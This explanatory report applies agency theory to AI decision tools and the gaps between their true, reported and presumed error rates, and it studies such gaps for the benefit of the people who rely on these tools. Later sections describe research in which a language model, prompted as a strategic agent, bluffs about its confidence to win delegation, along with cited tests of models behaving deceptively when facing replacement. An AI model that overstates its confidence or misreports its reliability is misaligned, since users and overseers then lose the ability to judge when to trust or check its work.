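# When an AI Decision Tool's True Error Rate Differs from Its Reported One: Information Asymmetry Between Tools, Their Makers and Their Users

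## Principals, AI tools and the three error rates

An AI decision tool is software that takes in a case (a scan, a loan application, an invoice) and returns a judgement on which someone then acts. Every such tool is sometimes wrong, and people should decide how much to rely on it and how closely to check it based on how often it is wrong. Most of them don't know that rate and have only a figure from a sales brochure or test report, or an impression from the last few weeks. Agency theory, developed by economists, studies what happens when one party relies on another who knows more or whose conduct is hard to see. Economists built it for managers, employees and insurers. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it to AI, though it doesn't fit perfectly.

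Suppose a hospital buys software for reading chest X-rays and uses it in the emergency department. A doctor there looks at each scan alongside the software's flag and decides on treatment, and the patient bears the consequences. The vendor knows which scans it used for testing, which ones it left out, and how earlier versions performed. The hospital knows its own patients and scanners, and the score at which it has set the software to flag a scan. The doctor knows how long she looked at the scan before agreeing with the flag. The patient knows their symptoms, but may never have heard of the software. Each of them has some of the information needed to work out how often the software errs in this department, but quite possibly nobody has enough to do it.

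In agency theory, the *principal* relies on another party, the *agent*, to act or judge, and bears the result. One party can be both. The hospital is a principal when it buys from the vendor and an agent when it treats the patient. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain in banking, where a client relies on a wealth manager, who relies on an AI system. The AI system lacks any information that the client does not tell the manager, or that the manager does not pass on, unless someone asks for it or finds it elsewhere.

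*Hidden information* is something the agent knows about its quality and the principal does not, such as a vendor's knowledge that its software does badly on images from portable scanners. *Hidden action* is effort or conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe, such as the doctor's two-second glance. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the information gap can exist before the principal chooses an agent, since a job candidate knows his own failings better than the employer does. It can also continue after the work is done, when the employer still cannot tell whether he did it well. Economists also call hidden information *adverse selection* and hidden action *moral hazard*, terms from the insurance trade.

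### What delegation costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of what these problems cost. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to decide. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on *monitoring*, which here includes setting operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching the agent. The agent can spend money on *bonding*, which means guaranteeing good conduct or promising compensation for bad. Even then, the agent's decisions will differ somewhat from those that would be best for the principal, and the cost of that difference is the *residual loss*. Agency costs are the sum of all three.

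In the X-ray pipeline, monitoring is the hospital having a radiologist re-read 200 scans a month. Bonding is the vendor offering a refund if the software misses more than a stated share of cases. Residual loss is the collapsed lungs that everyone still misses. More monitoring makes sense only while it saves more than it costs, so a well-run hospital will usually tolerate some errors it could have found.

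Checking also has a limit that no budget can remove, because a principal who could check every piece of the agent's work perfectly might as well do the work. Dowding and Taylor (2024) make this point about a car owner and a mechanic in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*. Similarly, the hospital would have to read every scan itself to know for certain that the software read them all correctly.

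Jensen and Meckling's definition requires a contract between principal and agent, but a patient has no contract with the vendor of an AI tool. To include the patient, this report uses a wider definition, in which the principal is the party who relies on the agent and bears the result.

### Vendor, operator or software

Researchers answer the question of who the agent is in three ways, and the answer they choose determines whose motives and knowledge they examine.

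The vendor is the most conventional choice of agent. It wants sales, knows its product, and usually writes the error rate that the buyer reads. Dowding and Taylor describe a user who relies on a company, which builds an algorithm that serves both of them. The company can exploit secrecy and the user's lack of technical knowledge, as when a shopping site steers customers towards goods with a higher markup. They argue that the algorithm itself cannot exploit the user's ignorance in this way. They add that the company does not fully understand its own algorithm either. Some of the resulting errors will hurt the company, and a user who meets a bad outcome cannot readily tell whether exploitation or error caused it.

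The human operator is an agent too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, while an institution bears most of the consequences. In the paper's illustrative example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure −6; for the institution, the values are 14 and −12, and it bears only three tenths of the burden of his effort. If a task takes 3 units of effort and the worker does it by hand, he comes out 1.5 ahead on average. If he gives it to the AI and doesn't check the answer, he comes out 3.1 ahead, but the institution's value falls from 6.6 to 4.9. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes will delegate without checking. The worker in this model knows the AI's error rate, and the institution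 loses because its interests differ from his.

An operator who signs off on a decision may also have less control over it than the signature suggests. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the X-ray software determines which scans the doctor sees first and which findings appear on her screen, she keeps her formal authority but may have lost much of her real authority.

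The boldest approach treats the AI system as an agent in its own right. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue for this in the case of language models that take subtasks from a supervisor, which may be a person or another model. Such a model works from text that the supervisor does not see, and the supervisor may not see its intermediate reasoning either, so the model has information the supervisor lacks. Rauba and colleagues also argue that these models can develop goals that conflict with their assignment, and cite tests in which models facing replacement behaved deceptively. Those tests took place in simulated settings, so they are better evidence that such conduct is possible than of how common it is in a hospital or a bank. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies AI agents that report their confidence to users,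 and there the conflict is written into the agent's prompt, which states an objective that rewards the agent when the user delegates.

### An agent with no interests

The obvious objection to applying agency theory to an X-ray classifier is that the classifier has no desires. Agency theory is largely about how to pay people, and nobody can pay a classifier to try harder. Kolt takes this objection furthest, arguing that bonuses and penalties work by harnessing self-interest, while AI systems do not by default value money or freedom. An engineer could perhaps build in such a preference, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. AI systems also often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task, which has nothing to do with motivation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise concedes that most present-day AI agents arguably have no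 hidden agenda.

The models make other awkward assumptions. An online essay, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, describes a literature search, done with help from contract theorists, that found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce the contract, and their conclusions tend to change when their assumptions change. The classic models also assume that the principal knows the direction and size of the agent's bias, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), but buyers of AI software rarely have this information.

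Much of this is right, and it is a strong argument against trying to fix a classifier with incentives, but it does not show that the losses go away. Private information causes losses even among parties who want the same thing, a problem economists study in team theory. Radner (2018) defines a team as a set of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. A team can do badly even though no member has a reason to cheat, because the member making a decision may lack information that another member has.

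Kurz and colleagues make this precise with a small proof. They model the AI as an executor with no utility of its own, which does exactly what its instructions specify. Suppose two clients differ in a way that means no portfolio is best for both, but the AI receives identical information about them. Any fixed rule must then give both clients the same portfolio, so it can be right for at most one. Choosing at random does not help, because the odds would also be the same for both. The argument does not depend on how capable the system is, and it also applies to the X-ray software. If two patients produce the same image, and only one of them has an old scar that explains the shadow, software that receives only the image must treat them alike.

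They also tested the idea on eight decision situations built from four invented clients. The software correctly optimised whatever it received, but leaving out the client's liabilities produced two breaches of the client's cash needs, and leaving out the manager's terms produced two breaches of the firm's capacity. These constructed cases cannot show how often such breaches happen in banks, but they do separate three sources of loss: what the client fails to disclose, what the manager mistranslates, and what the software executes wrongly. Testing software against its specification can find only errors of execution, so a vendor can test honestly and carefully and still report an error rate that differs from the one the hospital sees in practice.

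Dowding and Taylor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In their example, an algorithm learns that someone who likes action films tends to pick posters with flames or damaged buildings on them, and it predicts well until the catalogue changes and the posters no longer match the films. They say this problem comes from information that is absent altogether, whereas ordinary agency problems come from information that one side has and the other lacks. Divergence can also be measured without attributing any motive. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal shopping agents, tests whether the average price of what the system recommends is higher for users whose data suggest wealth. Its analysis assumes neither intentions nor a utility function.

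So a plain classifier is an agent only in the limited sense that people rely on it and it can diverge from what they need. Questions about motive apply to the vendor who describes it and the operator who is supposed to check it. They may also apply to language models that have their own objective, whether from training or from a prompt. In all these cases, the principal's practical difficulty is that he has to act on some figure for how often the tool is wrong.

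### True, reported and presumed

The *true error rate* is how often the tool is wrong in actual use, given the cases it handles, its alarm threshold and the definition of a correct answer being applied. The *reported error rate* is the figure stated in a vendor's claims, a test's results or the tool's own output. The *presumed error rate* is the one the principal believes and acts on, whether or not anyone has stated it.

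A tool's true error rate depends on the setting as well as the software. If the hospital lowers the alarm threshold, or starts counting small lung collapses as cases when it previously counted only large ones, the true error rate changes even though the software is the same.

The *reporting gap* is the true rate minus the reported rate, and the *belief gap* is the true rate minus the presumed rate. A positive gap means the tool is worse than reported or presumed. Suppose the vendor reports 2%, the doctor distrusts vendors and privately assumes 5%, and the true rate is 10%. The reporting gap is 8 percentage points, but the belief gap is only 5 because of her distrust. If she had assumed 15%, the belief gap would be minus 5, and she would be checking a tool that is more accurate than she thinks.

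The figures often count different kinds of error, though the discussion so far assumes they count the same kind. A tool that sorts cases into alarm and all-clear can go wrong in at least two ways. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that set off the alarm, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the tool clears. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the condition, and the *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct. The following example assumes a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both of which stay constant as the base rate changes.

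| Out of 10,000 cases | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Total error rate | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 15% |
| All-clears that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.1% |

When the condition becomes ten times rarer, the total error rate falls slightly, but the share of alarms that are correct drops from two in three to about one in seven. There are far fewer real cases to catch and slightly more healthy ones to misjudge, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

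A vendor might test the tool where the base rate is 10%, truthfully report that it errs in 5.5% of cases, and sell it to a clinic where the base rate is 1%. The reporting gap on total error is then slightly negative, because the tool errs less often in the clinic than the vendor reported. But a doctor who reads the brochure and concludes that about 5% of alarms will be false has a belief gap of roughly 80 points on the figure she cares about, since about 85% of alarms are false. The total error rate can also mislead about the tool's worth. In the same clinic, a device that never raised an alarm would be wrong in only 1% of cases, far fewer than the real tool, but it would find no one with the condition.

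### When a gap changes what people do

A wrong figure does not necessarily cause a loss. Suppose a clerk uses a tool to code invoices. Checking a result takes 3 minutes, and fixing an missed error later takes 60. Assume that a check always catches an error and that a caught error takes no extra time to fix. If the tool is wrong with probability *e*, an unchecked result takes 60*e* minutes to fix on average, so checking saves time when 60*e* is greater than 3, or when the error rate is above 5%.

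The tool's true error rate is 10%, but the clerk believes whatever rate the vendor reports. If the vendor reports 2%, she expects to lose 1.2 minutes on average per unchecked result. Checking takes 3 minutes, so she skips it. She actually loses 6 minutes on average per result, 3 more than checking would have taken, which adds up to 500 extra hours over 10,000 cases. If the vendor reports 6%, she expects to lose 3.6 minutes per unchecked result, so she checks every one. She would have done the same had she known the true rate, so she loses no time because of the 4-point gap between the reported and true rates.

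The reported rate can also be too high. If the true rate is 2% and the reported rate is 10%, she checks unnecessarily and wastes 1.8 minutes a case, or 300 hours over the same 10,000 cases. In general, she loses time only if the presumed rate and the true rate lie on opposite sides of 5%, and the loss then depends on how far the *true* rate is from 5%. If the reported rate is 4.9% and the true rate is 5.1%, she wrongly skips checking but loses only 10 hours.

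The clerk's choice of error rate also matters. Suppose her next tool looks for duplicate invoices, has the same sensitivity and specificity as the tool in the table, and works on a pile in which 1 invoice in 100 is a duplicate. Checking a result still takes 3 minutes, and an uncaught error of either kind still takes up 60. The total error rate is 5.05%, just above the 5% at which checking starts to save time, so she checks all 10,000 results and spends 500 hours. If she knew the error rates for alarms and all-clears separately, she would check only the 585 alarms. That would take about 29 hours, plus 10 hours for the ten duplicates that get through. Relying on the total error rate adds about 460 hours of work, even though the figure is accurate, because it doesn't separate alarms from all-clears.

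Huang and colleagues make the same separation in an extension of their model, where the worker acts on a believed success rate but the institution's results depend on the true one. When the true rate is 65% and the worker believes it is 70%, AI leaves the institution worse off across a wider range of worker abilities. When the worker believes it is 60%, he uses the AI less, which avoids some of the harm but also gives up some of the gain. The mistaken belief doesn't affect workers whose best choice is the same under either rate.

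Whether a gap between error rates is harmless therefore depends on the decision. The clerk who read 6% lost nothing, because she checked everything. But if her employer had a rule against buying any tool that was wrong more than 8% of the time, it relied on the same 6% to buy a tool that its rule excluded.

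## Models of a seller or system that gains from a good report

The vendor of the invoice tool made its sale by reporting an error rate of 6% when the true rate was 10%. Economists have studied sellers in this position since 1970. In their models, how far a buyer can rely on a report depends mainly on whether she can verify it and on how much the seller loses by making a false one.

### A market where buyers cannot judge the tools

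George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The standard example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden faults. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

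The argument carries over to AI tools. Suppose three vendors offer X-ray software to a hospital, with values and costs in thousands of dollars a year:

| Tool | True error rate | Worth to the hospital | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 6% | 70 | 55 |
| C | 12% | 30 | 10 |

Each tool is worth more to the hospital than it costs to supply, so all three sales would benefit both sides. But the hospital can't tell the tools apart, so it will pay no more than their average worth, about 67. Vendor A would lose money at that price and withdraws. The hospital knows that the best tool is gone, so it now offers at most 50, and vendor B withdraws too. Only the worst tool is sold, for 30 or less. The two lost sales would have created 35 of the 55 in total possible gains.

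No one has lied in this example. At the start, the hospital assumes an error rate of 6.7% for each tool, which is the correct average but not the true rate of any of them. By the end it assumes 12%, which is exactly right. The belief gap has closed, but the hospital has lost the chance to buy the better tools. Vendor A can't solve this by printing "2%" on its brochure, because vendor C can print the same figure. It needs a claim that would be expensive for C to copy, such as a warranty.

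The model fits software imperfectly because another copy costs almost nothing to make. A vendor that has already built a good tool may sell it at 67 rather than not sell it at all. The damage then comes earlier, when the vendor decides whether to spend money on making the tool better than its rivals.

### When silence is bad news

The outcome changes completely if the hospital can verify a vendor's figure for free. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the theory of this case to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which a seller can withhold information but cannot lie.

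If five vendors with true error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% all stay silent, the hospital presumes the average, 6%, for each. The vendors at 2% and 4% are better than average, so they publish their figures. The hospital then presumes 8%, the average of the remaining three, for any vendor that stays silent. This gives the vendor at 6% a reason to publish, which raises the presumed rate for silent vendors to 9%, so the vendor at 8% publishes too. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from publishing, and the hospital can infer its rate from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it closes every belief gap without a disclosure law.

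The process also stops easily if publishing is costly. Suppose that publishing a verified figure costs a vendor as much as a 2.5-point rise in its presumed error rate would. The vendors at 2% and 4% still publish, but the vendor at 6% doesn't, because publishing would lower its presumed rate by only 2 points, from 8% to 6%. Three vendors stay silent, and the hospital presumes 8% for all of them, which is 2 points too high for the vendor at 6% and 2 points too low for the one at 10%.

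There is a similar effect when some vendors honestly don't know their tools' error rates. Suppose half the vendors at each error rate have never run a proper test, and the hospital doesn't know which ones. Vendors that have tested their tools and found rates of 8% or 10% can then stay silent and pass for vendors with no figure to publish. The hospital's best estimate for a silent vendor is about 6.9%, so a vendor that knows its rate is 10% benefits from a belief gap of about 3 points.

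Unravelling also depends on the buyer being suspicious of silence. If a purchasing manager keeps assuming that silent vendors have a 6% error rate, the vendors at 8% and 10% face no pressure to disclose. Even a suspicious buyer will assume the wrong rate if the verified figure comes from scans unlike the hospital's own.

### Claims that cost nothing

A vendor can also make claims that cost it nothing and that the buyer can't verify. Economists call this *cheap talk*, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the classic account of it in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their model has a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford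 and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem is correct, and they supplied a sound proof.

A vendor can credibly report a range for its tool's error rate even when it can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%, and the hospital decides how much to check the tool based on the rate it presumes. The vendor would like the hospital to presume a rate 2 points below the true one, because heavy checking makes the tool look like poor value but too little checking leads to accidents that hurt the vendor too. Assume the vendor dislikes overshooting and undershooting that target equally. If the hospital believed exact figures, a vendor with a true rate of 10% would claim 8%, so the hospital can't keep believing them.

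Now suppose the vendor says only "below 14%" or "above 14%", and the hospital assumes the middle of the range, 7% or 17%. A vendor whose true rate is exactly 14% would like the hospital to assume 12%. Both 7% and 17% are 5 points from that, so this vendor has no preference between the two messages. A vendor with a lower rate does better by saying "below", and one with a higher rate does better by saying "above". The vendor therefore reports the range truthfully, and the hospital can believe the report. With a 2-point conflict of interest, an equilibrium can have at most two ranges, and once the conflict reaches 5 points, the hospital can learn nothing from the vendor's message.

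An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this model gives the example of an employer who asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the employer learns nothing. A vendor that wants the lowest possible presumed error rate, whatever the true rate, is in the same position as those applicants. An unverified accuracy claim therefore deserves some belief only if the vendor would also be harmed when customers trust the tool too much.

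### Paying for accuracy

An AI system that states its confidence in each case is easier to hold to account, because someone can compare its reports with what happened. A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on her forecast and the outcome. A poorly chosen rule can reward her for overstating her confidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows this with an expert whose reward equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she is 70% sure that it will rain, an honest forecast earns her an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while claiming to be certain of rain earns her an average of 0.70.

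A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast gives the forecaster her best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If our forecaster believes the chance is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The extra penalty is always the square of her exaggeration, so a small exaggeration adds very little to it. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), meteorologists first developed these rules to summarise how well probabilistic forecasts performed, and economists now use them to find out what people believe.

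All of this assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studies forecasters who also care about the decision. In his example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. He can gain by exaggerating the chance of rain, even under a proper scoring rule.

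Boutilier proposes adjusting the payment so that the forecaster's total reward, including his private gain, follows a proper scoring rule. If the kickback is $50, the mayor can pay him by such a rule and deduct $50 whenever she chooses the hall. This requires her to know about the kickback. If she knows its size only roughly, she can't guarantee an honest forecast, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will distort it and how much she will lose.

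Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, apply the problem to AI agents in a setting where such deductions are impossible. An agent knows the chance that an action will succeed and reports a figure for it to a principal, who decides whether to let the agent act. The agent is penalized for inaccuracy under a proper score and gains if the principal approves. In the running example, which uses the Brier score, approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale as the penalty, and the principal wants to approve only actions with at least a 40% chance of success.

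Suppose she approves every report of 40% or more. An agent with a 10% chance can claim 40%, because it loses 0.09 by exaggerating by 0.3, which is exactly what it gains from approval. She therefore approves any action with a chance above 10%. If she raises the threshold to 70%, exaggerating to reach it is worthwhile only for agents whose true chance is at least 40%, so she approves exactly the actions she wants.

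The principal's decisions are now perfect, but many of the reports are false. Every action with a true chance of success between 40% and 70% is reported as having a 70% chance. At the bottom of that range, the reported error rate is 30% and the true one is 60%. This gap doesn't harm the principal, who only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 40%, but it would harm an insurer who relied on the reported 70%.

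Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect screening is possible, the approval rule that serves the principal best also gives some agents a reason to misreport. She could restore honesty by ignoring the reports when she decides, but then they would be useless to her. To set the higher bar, she must know how much the agent values approval compared with its score, and the bar can still fail. In the running example, if approval is worth more than 0.36, an agent with slightly less than a 40% chance will claim 100%, and no bar can keep it out.

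### The Confidence Game

Many users of an AI system cannot score its reports or reduce its pay, and can only stop relying on it. *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, models an agent restrained only by the threat of losing the user.

A user has a task, and success is worth *r* to her. She can do it herself with effort *e* and always succeed, or she can pay a fee *c*, smaller than *e*, to delegate it to an AI agent that may fail. The agent keeps the fee whether or not it succeeds. Each task is either easy for the agent, with a high chance of success, or hard, with a low chance. The agent knows which it is and sends one of two reports, high or low.

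The user is unsure about the agent's *ability*, which is the share of tasks it finds easy, and its *honesty*. The agent is either honest and always reports its true chance of success, or strategic and reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds. The user revises her beliefs about both traits after each report. She also sees whether the agent succeeded, but only if she delegates the task, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid leaving evidence by getting itself turned down.

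Doing the task herself is worth *r* − *e* to the user, and delegating it is worth *rp* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds. She should therefore delegate only when *p* is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

Suppose *r* is 10, *e* is 5 and *c* is 2, so the threshold is 0.7. The agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. She gets 5 from doing any task herself, and an average of 7 from delegating an easy task and 1 from delegating a hard one. If every agent were honest, she would delegate the easy tasks, do the hard ones herself, and average 6.

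If every agent is strategic and claims high confidence every time, a high report gives her no information. The chance of success after one is 60%, the average over all tasks, so she stops delegating and her payoff returns to 5. If half the agents are honest, high reports come from all the easy tasks and half the hard ones. The chance of success after a high report is then 70%, and she is indifferent between delegating and doing the work herself.

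The *Confidence Game* paper summarises her position in a *trust index*, the chance that a task is easy divided by the chance that it is hard and the agent is strategic. When every strategic agent bluffs, the index equals the odds that a high report is genuine. With these numbers, delegating after a high report is worthwhile only if the index is at least 2.

| Share of agents that are honest | Success after a high report | Trust index | Average value to a user who knows that strategic agents bluff | Average value to a user who believes every report |
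|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 70% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 80% | 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 90% | No limit | 6 | 6 |

A high report always implies an error rate of 10%. When half the agents are honest, the true error rate after a high report is 30%, and this 20-point gap eliminates everything the user could have gained from delegation.

### Why honesty does not last

The paper's central theorem is that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium, in either round. In the last round, this is because an agent with a hard task earns the fee by claiming high confidence and has no future business to lose.

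In the first round, a strategic agent does have future business to lose, but that is not enough to keep it honest. Suppose the user expected every agent to be honest. She would take a high report as proof that the task was easy. Easy tasks also fail sometimes, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and think no worse of the agent. A strategic agent could then bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. An honest low report would lose it the fee and make it look less able.

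The first-round result depends on an extra assumption that rules out last-round behaviour that leaves both sides worse off than they need to be. Without this assumption, Arghal and colleagues can construct an equilibrium in which the agent reports honestly. The agent still gains nothing from telling the truth in that equilibrium, because it gets the same payoff from either report.

When the user delegates only after a high report, how often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future. If one failure would end the user's trust, the agent weighs the current fee against the risk of losing the next one. In the example, a bluff on a hard task fails 70% of the time, so the agent always bluffs if it values the current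 fee at more than 70% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It never stops completely, because if no agent bluffed, a failure would no longer end the user's trust.

An agent can also gain by calling an easy task hard, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this less likely because they give a high report on every easy task. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest, whatever the fee, effort or reward. Whenever strategic agents under-report in equilibrium, they also bluff by overstating their chances on some hard tasks.

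The model's simplifications matter most when someone applies it to a real tool. Its second round represents the whole of a longer relationship, and its user never delegates just to learn how good the agent is, whereas a hospital could run a trial or collect a thousand outcomes before judging a tool. The model also allows only two possible reports, so every lie is a large one. A system that reports percentages could report 82% instead of 78%, which is much harder to catch. Finally, the model assumes that the agent wants fees, which may not be true of a real tool. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can unintentionally produce a similar motive, but an ordinary X-ray classifier has no such motive. A vendor that charges a flat annual licence gains nothing from one more delegated scan, although it still wants the hospital to renew.

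### Testing a language model

To test whether a real system would behave like the strategic agent, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role. They told the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and asked it to report one of those two figures. Because the model did not have to estimate anything, any false report was a response to the incentives. The threshold for delegation was 60%. The researchers created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about honesty and ability and the weight on the current fee. In each situation, they asked the model 20 times about an easy task and 20 times about a hard one, and they got 3,999 valid answers in total.

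The model had information that it would probably fail the hard tasks, but it reported high confidence on 56% of them. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. In 75 of the 100 situations, it reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks.

The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The result therefore shows that the model will misreport when an instruction makes it profitable, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do without such an instruction. The rate of bluffing also depends on the prompt's wording. Of the five versions for which the paper gives a rate, this one produced the least bluffing, and another produced 86%.

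The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. Its stated expectations help explain why. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of her doing so at 68% on average. It also expected failure to put its reputation at risk in situations where it could not. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken beliefs. When it expected the two reports to have different payoffs, it chose the one with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time.

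A second experiment removed two of the simplifications by making the model judge its own chance of being right and letting it report any confidence from 0 to 1. The model answered each multiple-choice mathematics question once in plain form and once as a strategic agent in the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
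| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Right answers among those with at least 90% confidence | 87% | 74% |

The model was overconfident even without an incentive, and the game doubled its overconfidence. Part of the increase came from a drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The model's reported confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the game, its average confidence was 29 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game it was only 14 points higher. The model could choose any figure, yet it reported complete certainty in 56% of its answers in the game.

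### What the misreporting would cost

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose over two rounds because of the bluffing in the first experiment. They measured the loss as a share of the gain from delegation, which is the extra value a user would get from having an honest agent rather than doing every task herself. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of that gain.

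Lost information accounts for 71% of this loss, and the user's mistaken trust accounts for the rest. In the worked example, the user averages 6 with honest agents. If every agent bluffs, a user who knows it averages 5 and a user who believes the reports averages 4. Scepticism can raise her average from 4 to 5 but not to 6, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

The researchers calculated the 68% from the model's answers, without human users. They assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which accounts for about two-thirds of the loss, and that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When they told the model that it had low ability, in a test with fewer situations and a different prompt, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

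The result depends heavily on how many agents are able. If every agent is strategic and none is able, a user who believes the reports loses 562% of the potential gain and ends up far worse off than with no AI. If all of them are able, she loses 36%. She breaks even when about 64% are able. Above 73%, she does better than a user who knows how often agents bluff but underestimates how able they are, because that user turns away agents that would have succeeded.

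## Models of learning: why use may not reveal the true error rate

Experience with a tool should correct a buyer who starts with a wrong figure for its error rate, if she sees the right answer after every case. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models people who practise judging claims with an AI assistant and read an explanation after each one. The explanation shows whether the assistant was right, so a wrong stated error rate influences them less as they practise.

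Many users never find out whether a tool's decision was right. A bank that rejects a loan applicant, for example, doesn't learn whether he would have repaid. The user in *The Confidence Game* had the same problem with tasks she did herself, and a strategic agent could exploit it. A user can also fail to learn the tool's error rate even when nobody is lying to her.

### No biopsy, no result

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision maker who supervises a machine, such as a doctor with software that recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor forms her own opinion of each patient and makes the final choice. She finds out whether the software was right only if she orders the biopsy, which reveals whether the patient has cancer. She doesn't know whether the software is better than she is, and she revises her belief about this after each biopsy.

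Some invented numbers show how this works. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy if she puts the chance of cancer at 20% or more. On her own, she catches 80% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy patients. The software manages either 90% on both counts or 70% on both, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. After each biopsy, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she has the better version by the following amounts:

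| Biopsy result | Software advised a biopsy | Software advised against one |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90/70, or about 1.29 | 10/30, or about 0.33 |
| No cancer | 10/30, or about 0.33 | 90/70, or about 1.29 |

Suppose she starts 60% sure that the software is the better version. One correct alarm raises that to 66%, and one false alarm lowers it to 33%. A mistake cancels about 4.4 correct recommendations, so her trust grows only if the software is right more than 4.4 times as often as it is wrong in the cases she checks.

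With these numbers, she follows the software when she thinks it is probably better than she is, and otherwise follows her own judgement. If the software really is the better version, 1,000 patients give her this evidence:

| | Following the software | Following her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 260 | 320 |
| Software was right | 180 | 288 |
| Software was wrong | 80 | 32 |
| Right for each time wrong | 2.25 | 9 |
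| Her trust tends to | fall | rise |

When the doctor follows the software, she orders biopsies only for the patients it flags. It also correctly clears 720 healthy patients, but she gets no results for them and so doesn't count them in its favour. She does see the false alarms, which lower her trust until she goes back to her own judgement. She then orders biopsies for some patients the software would have cleared, sees that it was usually right about them, and begins to trust it again.

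De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough. In the example, that means a base rate below about 33%, provided she would still follow the software or her own judgment, whichever she knew to be better. The cycle leads to more errors, because she makes the wrong choice for 10% of patients when she follows the software and for 20% when she doesn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, which describes the research, points out that the setting itself can prevent her from learning whether she or the software is better. Her colleagues might instead blame a prejudice against machines, often called algorithm aversion.

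### Becoming certain of the wrong answer

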